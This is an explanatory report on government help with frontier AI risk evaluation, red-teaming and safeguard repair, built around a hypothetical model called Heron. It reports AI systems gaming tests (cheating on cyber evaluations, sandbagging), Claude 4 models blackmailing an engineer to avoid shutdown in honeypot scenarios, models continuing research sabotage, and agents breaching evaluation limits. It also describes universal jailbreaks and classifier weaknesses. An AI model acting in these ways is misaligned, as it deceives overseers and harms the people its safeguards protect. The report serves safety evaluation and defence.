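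Testing on unseen tasks keeps tuning from biasing the score, but a gang targeting one company's network can adjust its methods to that network for as long as it likes. Even a fair average on unseen tasks may therefore understate the danger to a single target, so the developer might also want to test what happens when experts spend weeks on one case.

The AI Security Institute found that raising an agent's compute limit changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing, so a single success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the compute budget. Heron's developer could report results at several budgets and match them to different attackers, since a state can make far more attempts than the gang. If attackers could spend more than the evaluators did, NIST advises developers to account for the difference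 when interpreting the results.

Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's agents could act against real targets because they had been given internet access, as a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests before resuming most of the paused evaluations. Publishing these changes may help companies avoid the same mistake. Australia's government also has a guide on the subject, *Securing AI testing environments*.

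### Scoring the results

Some results are easy to score, such as whether Heron found the hidden string. Others need judgement. An expert may have to decide whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, but hiring experts to read thousands of answers is too expensive. Developers therefore use models as graders, which introduces a new source of error.

In Inspect's tutorial, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user chooses another grader. That may be fine for a question about storing passwords, but it would be a poor way to find out whether Heron is concealing something. The International Network advises evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and perhaps to use several graders. UK AISI has published a statistical method for assessing how reliable a grader is.

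A model can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may look up the answer online, find a solution file left on the machine or switch off the check it was supposed to pass. American testers have had similar trouble, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a December write-up of how models cheat on tests of agents. Evaluators can catch much of this by reading transcripts, using software to flag suspicious passages when there are too many transcripts to read.

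Transcripts also help with the opposite error, in which a simple scorer counts a refusal as a lack of ability. The network wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on during the test. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. UK AISI has tried ten methods for detecting this, which developers can use as a starting point.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

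Suppose the evaluators send the retrained Heron 300 independent plain requests for attack code, and it never gives a harmful answer. They may be tempted to report a rate of zero. But if the true rate were *p*, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. The evaluators can look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

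At 95% confidence, the test is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three. After *n* independent attempts without a harmful result, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If customers went on to send a million similar requests, the test result would be consistent with Heron giving anywhere from zero to about 10,000 harmful answers. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the evaluators would need about 300,000 attempts without a harmful result.

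A 1% success rate is also less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. An attacker with a 1% chance on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

The rule assumes the attempts are independent. If the evaluators write 30 requests and send each one ten times, they get 300 answers but perhaps only 30 useful pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where Heron always treats the same request in the same way, the correct value of *n* is 30 and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

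NIST's AI 800-3 helps evaluators distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Developers usually care about the wider population, because customers will make requests that weren't in the test. Estimates for the wider population are also more uncertain, since the evaluators might have happened to choose unusual questions. In NIST's results on GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

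NIST also demonstrates a method, the generalised linear mixed model, that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of reasoning problems, models averaged about 83%. On the set that used small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On the set that tested formal logic, the pattern was reversed. Repeating questions would therefore add less information in the first set than in the second. The method often gives more precise estimates than simpler methods, but it needs more assumptions. It would only partly help Heron's evaluators, because 300 identical results contain no variation from which to estimate how closely related the attempts were.

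Larger samples also can't compensate for weak elicitation. The 1% limit applies only to the kind of request that the evaluators sent. A persistent attacker got past the retrained Heron's safeguards one time in fifty, which is twice the supposed upper limit. Both figures can be correct, because the 300 plain requests didn't test what the attacker was doing.

The problem can be worse in a test of ability. If a break-in takes 80 messages and the evaluators stop every attempt after 30, Heron will fail every time, whether they run 300 attempts or 300,000. After 300,000 failures, they could report a limit of one in 100,000 for something Heron might do reliably if allowed more messages. Poor grading also distorts the limit. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, the limit from 300 apparently clean attempts doubles from 1% to 2%.

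### Writing the conclusion

The evaluators now have to report their findings to the people in charge of training and release. They should explain that 300 independent plain requests produced no harmful answer, that the true rate for such requests could still be about 1%, and that a more persistent attacker had more success. These findings do not support the conclusion that Heron cannot carry out a cyberattack. The evaluators should also describe the tools, budgets and graders behind the result.

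Government guidance helps developers document their risk evaluations. NIST recommends describing each method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it and explaining how the test tasks relate to the threat model. The International Network wants evaluators to keep full logs and record the exact version of the model, because the same model can perform differently when another company hosts it. In November 2024 UK AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

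*Declare and Justify* (2024) is more demanding. It argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their conclusions, including that the threat models are complete, the stand-in tasks are valid and the elicitation was strong enough. It says developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, and argues that regulation should halt development when they can't. A developer who disagrees with halting development could still find the list of assumptions useful. If Heron's evaluators can't explain why 30 messages were enough, the release team should know that before relying on the result.

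Shared guidance is weakest on this final step. The network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a developer can follow it closely and still draw too strong a conclusion from a good test.

### Shared blind spots and leaked tests

Using common methods can make developers more likely to all miss the same danger. Suppose three developers each have a one-in-five chance of overlooking some danger. The chance that all three overlook it is one in 125 if their tests are independent, but it may be one in five if they all use the same flawed test.

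The existing guides have gaps that could spread this way. The network's guide mostly covers ability tests that software can grade. It excludes red-teaming, harmful tendencies, studies of how much a model helps people, and most problems specific to testing agents. A developer that relied on it alone might learn how much Heron knows about hacking but not whether it can complete a break-in. The network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favor whatever software can easily score.

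AI 800-2 also covers only automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the first draft for comment in January 2026, and the international network was still citing that draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents. An agent that succeeds half the time on average may succeed every time on half its tasks or half the time on all of them, and the two would be useful to a criminal in quite different ways.

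The usual reply is that developers can share software and reporting rules while varying the tests. Inspect makes this fairly easy, since a company can write its own dataset, solver and scorer. NIST lets developers use other practices if they explain why those work equally well. Shared methods can also expose mistakes. For example, after UK AISI reported cheating in its evaluations, every developer had a reason to check for cheating in its own.

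This reply is persuasive, but busy teams tend to copy examples and leave default settings alone. The risk may increase if common practice becomes a formal standard. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not intended to mandate requirements, but expresses the hope that best practice will later inform technical standards. Regular revision would help, as would asking outside teams to test for the same danger using a different method.

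Leaked test questions are a more immediate problem. Inspect Evals, the companion to Inspect, has more than 200 ready-made tests from public benchmarks. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* names the London non-profit as its maintainer. Anyone can inspect these tests and suggest corrections, but developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers. Heron's training team could then spoil a test by accident.

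Held-out tests reduce this risk. NIST has launched a voluntary programme, AITE, that evaluates models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will initially focus on models that process images as well as text, so it won't show whether Heron can break into a network. Secret tests also have drawbacks for internal work, because the company can't run them whenever it likes and its staff can't check the questions for errors.

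A sensible developer would use both public benchmarks and private tests. Public benchmarks help it find bugs in its testing software and compare Heron with other models. For its final conclusion, it would rely more on private tests that the training team has never seen, and it would replace them from time to time. A government could publish the method and a few sample questions and keep the rest private.

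### Small and open-weight developers

In principle, a five-person company can get the same public help as OpenAI. It can download Inspect and read every NIST guide for free. Inspect works with open-weight models on a company's own computers. In June 2026 UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, which explains how to isolate untrusted code, control the cost of calls to other companies' models and host the largest open-weight models. The institute wrote it for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation starting from scratch.

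Small developers are less able to use this help. They may not have a biologist to write tasks, a statistician to analyse results or the money for thousands of long attempts. The International Network acknowledges that it doesn't yet know which checks evaluators with few resources should prioritise. Some tools reduce the cost. UK AISI's optstop, for example, could save a small company a lot of computing time by stopping tests once the results are precise enough. But safe testing also takes skill. UK AISI had support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when it repaired its own testing environment, and a start-up can't count on such help.

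Governments give closer help mainly to the largest companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a focus on frontier models, with tests of open-source models "where relevant". This focus is reasonable because the most capable models probably pose the greatest new risks. But a smaller company can still train a dangerous specialised biological model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies.

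Open-weight developers also need different tests because their users can remove safeguards or train the model further. Testing only the released version, with its refusals in place, isn't enough. NIST advises red teams to consider attackers with direct access to a model's code and parameters, and notes that a developer has very limited ability to withdraw weights once they are public. If Heron were open-weight, its evaluators would have to fine-tune it as an attacker might and then repeat the break-in test before publishing anything.

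Government tests of released open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, inform the public and other companies of risks, and may help the developer with its next model. But by then the developer can't change the weights that people have already downloaded.

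## Turning test findings into changes to training and safeguards

Suppose UK AISI's red team reports a universal jailbreak in Heron, an attack that works on many different forbidden requests. The developer then has to find out why it works, choose a remedy and check that the remedy holds. Government testers can help with all of this, but there is much better public evidence of them helping with filters and product settings than with model training.

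### From report to retest

The developer's engineers begin by reproducing the attack, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have stopped it. They need to know which version of Heron the testers used, with what settings, and how often the attack succeeded. An attack that works on average once in 200 attempts has more than a 75% chance of failing 50 times in a row, even if nobody has fixed anything.

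Next they look for the cause. Heron may have answered because its refusal training never covered this kind of request. A filter may have misread the message, or a mistake in the product's settings may have let some traffic bypass the filter. The testers see the same harmful answer in each case, but each cause needs a different repair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now handles problems in a model's behaviour. Staff propose a root cause and test it, for example by training with and without a suspect part of the training programme. They look for a remedy that also improves results on a held-out evaluation, then apply it to a large training run and watch for side effects.

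After the repair, the developer repeats the original attack and checks that Heron still answers harmless requests. It also keeps the attack as a regression test and runs it on every later version in case the fault returns. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company did this for its model Astra with all the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Meanwhile, the government testers try to find a way around the repair.

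Government testers often find ways around a developer's safeguards. UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and fixes on GPT-5.6 in 2026, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. An outsider would probably find it harder to break the safeguards, because the testers could see the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations and a criminal couldn't. Still, the two organisations were blocking individual attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

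OpenAI's internal testing of GPT-5.6 shows that a successful retest can cover only a narrow range of attacks. Its best automated attack solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, 10% against the first version of the safeguards, and none after more repairs. This is a good result against that attack, but it is very little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against the others that UK AISI went on finding.

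### What each remedy can fix

Filtering the training data is the most thorough remedy, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered language models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, so filtering would protect less well against a user with a good search tool. UK AISI was less confident that the effects of filtering would survive fine-tuning in protein models, so durability may depend on the kind of model.

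Filtering would also require Heron's developer to train the model again from the start, so the developer would more likely save the filter for Heron's successor. It would have trouble deciding what to remove, since the code that teaches a model to find security flaws is useful to defenders as well. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research on a possible alternative, which confines such knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off.

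Further safety training changes how a finished model responds. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. But training can make a model less safe on dangerous requests while making it more willing to answer harmless ones, so developers need both measures to judge a change. On OpenAI's biology tests, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, and answered 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7%.

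Classifiers are separate programs that sort content into categories. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block potentially harmful content. Heron's developer could update such a classifier without changing Heron itself, so an update is the obvious remedy for a newly discovered jailbreak. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the model's own refusals so that an attack on one is less likely to defeat the other.

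Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block innocent users, but both problems have shrunk. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) needs a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Results for hacking are weaker. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of cyber cases.

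If these measures aren't enough, the developer can restrict access. This doesn't change Heron's abilities, but it reduces the number of people who can misuse them. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later. The approach depends on how well the developer vets users, and a developer that has already published the model's weights can't use it.

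Delaying further training makes sense when the training has become dangerous or the developer needs time for another remedy. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations accidentally compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used the pause to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring, and held back a large training run until 28 August 2026. The pause was not a response to a government finding.

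### What Anthropic and OpenAI repaired in 2025

The best public record of government feedback to developers dates from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each described about a year of work with CAISI and UK AISI. The two governments' accounts are much shorter. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Both it and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refer readers to the companies for more information, so most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the companies whose products had the faults.

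The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI received early access and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but its specialists later built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about the attack.

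UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse was slower and broader. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off parts of its defences on request so the testers could examine the other parts separately.

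UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further. Some faults were in the product's configuration and let material bypass the moderation system. Testing the model alone would have missed these faults, which is a good reason to let government testers try the whole product. OpenAI did not say how long the repairs took.

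OpenAI also reported UK AISI's conclusion that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have had their account banned. OpenAI had disabled bans for the testers, which, along with their inside knowledge, helped them find some failures that criminals would have had great difficulty finding.

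The two institutes focused on classifiers in their work with Anthropic. They tested several versions before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes had access to models with protection ranging from none to full, as well as design documents, known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. The teams were in touch daily at critical times.

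Most of the weaknesses arose because the classifiers relied on some text they should have ignored or failed to recognise some disguised harmful content. Anthropic patched several of these faults individually. In one case it judged a patch too narrow and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. When it published its account, it was still improving its defences using another jailbreak that the testers' automated system had recently produced. Anthropic didn't say how long any repair took.

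In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that its biosecurity work with the two companies had found dozens of vulnerabilities. That count doesn't show how many were serious. All four organisations also had reasons to advertise a successful partnership, and neither company described a report that it had rejected or failed to fix. Even so, government testing very likely led to real repairs, because both companies admitted to specific and rather embarrassing faults, and the testers publicly endorsed their accounts.

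### A classifier for nuclear questions

In all these cases, government staff attacked defences that a company had already built. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a new defence.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 in a top secret environment, apparently the first time anyone had put a frontier model in one. After a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.

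NNSA and Anthropic couldn't show each other their best test data, because NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. They therefore tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples NNSA had supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. NNSA checked that the scores matched the right labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

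Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the announcement that August, with its headline figure of 96% accuracy. In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, which made 96.2% of its labels correct. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures also reveal roughly what was in the test. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then:

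0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or around 80 if the total was 300. By the rule of three, a classifier with no false alarms in 80 independent attempts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a lower rate would matter because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. Suppose 100,000 people ask harmless nuclear questions, ten others want help with a weapon, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The classifier would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

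The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic applied it to part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. These anecdotes are encouraging, but Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for real use. A detection rate would be even harder to establish, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

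NNSA gave Anthropic what it needed for a safeguard without declassifying the knowledge behind it. This method may matter more than the safeguard's score, and Anthropic planned to share it with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI has tried to measure whether safeguards in general are improving. Its best-known result, in the AI Security Institute's trends report, compares two leading AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert searched each system for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer requests about biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the earlier system, where a publicly known weakness was enough, and more than seven hours on the later one, which required a new attack. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which the institute reports as "40x".

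The UK government announced this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes the result sound more general than it is. The institute compared two systems, which it didn't name, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. Basic, widely available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of other recent systems. Even the well-defended systems were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, and open-weight models remained easy to break on every subject. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

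Hours of expert effort are also an imperfect measure of danger. A novice would need far longer than seven hours, and might get an answer that was wrong or impossible to follow. But automation could reduce the expert effort required. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from government help. UK AISI tested two different systems, rather than one system before and after its advice. In the meantime, several companies had added new layers of protection and worked harder at finding jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing.

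Another of the institute's results at least suggests that help could matter. Using data from a public competition, it found little relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). The institute concluded that safeguards mostly depend on how much effort a company puts into them. Government testers add to that effort and can direct it at the right faults. To measure their contribution, UK AISI could have new attackers who know nothing of its earlier findings test the same system before and after the repairs. It could then compare the improvement with that of a similar system whose developer received no reports.

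### When a model learns the test

A better score after a repair can also be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues studied this danger in relation to a problem with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers averaged results from three "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to misbehave. One tested for blackmail, and the other two gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

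The obvious first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1%, so the problem would have seemed nearly solved to anyone who looked only at the honeypots.

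But training on test-like cases brought no improvement on Anthropic's separate automated audit, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a human faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These conversations looked quite unlike the honeypots, but training on them reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as the more direct method did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19%.

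Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. However, those experiments come from one company and mostly used two sizes of model, and the audit covers only a limited range of misbehaviour.

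Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. Heron's developer should train against the attack that UK AISI reported, but it shouldn't treat success against that attack as evidence that Heron will resist the next one.

Astra's results show how much the choice of test can matter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a honeypot test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But in UK AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, published four weeks later, Astra did worse than its predecessors. The tests cover different behaviour, and there is no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on its honeypots. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have been too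 confident that the problem was fixed.

### How much the testers should reveal

Giving Heron's developer more examples helps it reproduce the fault faster, but government testers also make it easier for the developer to train Heron to pass those examples without learning anything broader.

Suppose UK AISI has 200 prompts that exploit the same general weakness, and Heron complies with 40% of them. The institute gives the developer 100 and keeps the rest. After retraining, Heron complies with two of the shared prompts and 31 of the held-back ones. Its compliance rate has fallen by 38 percentage points on the shared prompts but only nine on the held-back ones, and the nine-point drop could be chance. If Heron had complied with only five of the held-back prompts, the developer would have good reason to think it had fixed the general weakness.

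How much detail testers should share depends on the remedy. For an ordinary software flaw like those in ChatGPT Agent, or a fault in a product's configuration, CAISI should tell the company everything, because the engineers have to find the fault and can check directly that they have fixed it. For a classifier, the testers might share every attack but write new variations for the retest. For a model's general tendencies, such as a willingness to deceive, they could describe the pattern and its likely cause, give a few examples and keep most of the test private.

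A serious objection to withholding information from developers is that a tester who conceals a working attack leaves users exposed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI also both attribute the success of their 2025 work to close contact and extensive sharing. The best solution is probably for governments to withhold the means of generating new tests rather than known attacks. They could tell the developer about every serious weakness immediately, then generate new tests when the developer says it has fixed the problem. This takes more work, and a small institute may not have enough staff.

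Even a secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If Heron's developer submits ten retrained versions and releases the one with the best score, it has fitted Heron to the test without seeing the questions. A government tester can limit this by scoring only a few versions and regularly replacing the questions. It can also report broad results instead of exact scores, though the developer then learns less about what still needs work.

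### Changes to the models themselves

Nearly all the documented fixes prompted by government findings have been to the systems around a model. Companies retrained classifiers, corrected settings and changed how they enforce their rules. Even the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims only that the institute's findings strengthen "model safeguards". There is much less evidence that such findings have changed how a main model is trained.

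Apparent cases of government test findings changing a model's training tend to have other explanations. OpenAI's "focused training" in 2025 was for its classifiers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data where earlier models' refusals had been weak, but it didn't say who had found the weak points. Anthropic's own assessment of Claude 4 prompted the changes that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

UK AISI gives developers findings that could affect training. It tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case when the model started from scratch. When testers placed the model in a task where sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases, usually without telling the user. The model also tried to cheat in 12% of samples from the institute's cyber evaluations. OpenAI published these results but didn't connect them to any change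 in training.

In August 2026 UK AISI gave OpenAI a more urgent warning, that models had gone beyond the limits of a cyber evaluation in 19 cases. OpenAI counted two that involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was still in development, so the warning may have influenced its training, but OpenAI emphasised the lessons of the Hugging Face incident in its public explanation.

This evidence would be scarce even if governments had more influence than it suggests, because companies keep their training methods secret and a new training set reflects so many findings that nobody could easily trace one improvement to one report. Timing is probably a bigger obstacle. A developer can update a classifier in days, but it won't want to repeat months of training because of a report that arrives shortly before launch. To influence training, governments need to test early versions of a model, while its developer can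 still easily change the training.

Government testers also need access to the next version. During UK AISI's testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. In a later assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The company cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release, so it couldn't check the improvement before customers began using the model.

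## Helping developers assess risk before release

By the time Heron is ready for release, its developer has mixed results. Heron refuses plain requests for attack code, but a persistent attacker still gets past its safeguards one time in fifty. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on who will use Heron, what attackers can already get elsewhere and how much good the model could do. Governments can supply better evidence on nearly all of these points, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

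### What goes into the decision

Developers first assess what a model can do, and testers may disagree even about that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of Astra's tests and safeguards at release, reports rather different findings from two groups of testers. OpenAI's experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, found that it solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its own risk framework. A government tester could add results from tests built on classified knowledge of real attacks. The company would still choose the threshold and decide what to do when a model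 crosses it.

The developer then has to consider users and safeguards together. Suppose it opens Heron to a million people, 50 of whom want to break into a company's network, and each of the 50 makes 20 independent attempts to get past the safeguards. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, each attacker has about a 33% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98^20), so about 17 of them would. If the developer keeps the same model but bans accounts after five failed attempts, and the attackers can't open new ones, the chance falls to just under 10% and the number to about five. An attacker who gets one harmful answer also still has to complete the attack. OpenAI relies heavily on this point in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), arguing that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that it has put barriers along the whole chain.

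Intelligence agencies and police may know which groups are trying to obtain such models, how patient they are and how they disguise their accounts. Without this information, the developer would have to guess the number 50 in the example above. But the developer still has to design the product, and it can offer different versions to different people. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

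OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much such a choice matters. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that a flaw can be used in an attack. In Daybreak Blue, the configuration for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A company that releases both versions makes a separate risk judgement for each, and its judgement of the defenders' version depends mostly on how well it knows its customers.

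Defenders need that code to work out which flaws to fix first, so refusing them does harm too. OpenAI argued that broad access to GPT-5.6 would improve security because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It added that this opportunity might shrink as offensive abilities improved. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI sells access to the model, so it has a reason to find the argument convincing. Public agencies can check it against what they know about defenders. When Heron discovers a flaw, a small hospital is no safer until somebody writes a fix and the hospital installs it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions British government work to prepare for a possible "vulnerability patch wave", and Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs in the United States.

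Heron adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help from rival models. Government testers can check whether those models are as capable. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in tests of cyberattacks, The Decoder reported. Yet Anthropic gave Mythos only to a limited set of partners for defensive work, because of its large increase in capabilities, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT. The companies had different safeguards and views about risk, and a comparison of capabilities couldn't settle which of them was right.

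Comparisons with rivals can also mislead. If six successive releases each raise the total risk by 10%, none looks alarming compared with the one before, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. Together, however, they raise the risk by 77%. A government that sees all six is better placed to notice the total increase, though under a voluntary system it can only warn the companies about it.

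At the end of this process, someone has to judge the remaining risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report on Astra's safeguards to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The published version of the report leaves out details that might help attackers. Government experts could read the full version of a report like this before a release decision and look for weak assumptions, which would probably be more useful than another benchmark score. They can't calculate the right answer, because how much danger to accept for a given benefit is partly a question of values.

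### How much a clean test is worth

The better the test, the more its result should change the developer's opinion about Heron. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that Heron has crossed a danger threshold. The test flags 80% of models that have crossed it and 10% of those that haven't.

It helps to imagine 1,000 models like Heron. Of the 200 dangerous ones, the test flags 160 and misses 40. Of the 800 others, it flags 80 and clears 720. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore:

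160 / (160 + 80) ≈ 67%

And the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is:

40 / (40 + 720) ≈ 5%

A positive result is a good reason to hold the release and run a harder test, since a third of flagged models would be false alarms. A negative result is reassuring, but one in 19 cleared models would still be dangerous. That risk may be acceptable if crossing the threshold means more successful phishing emails, but it is hard to accept if the model could help shut down a power grid.

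The 5% figure also assumes that the test really does catch 80% of dangerous models. Testers who have only a few days, or who use basic tools, will catch fewer. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the negative result loses most of its value:

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% |

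If the test caught only 10% of dangerous models, it would flag dangerous and harmless models equally often, and a negative result would leave the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. The developer would have learned nothing about the risk, but could still present the result as evidence of safety.

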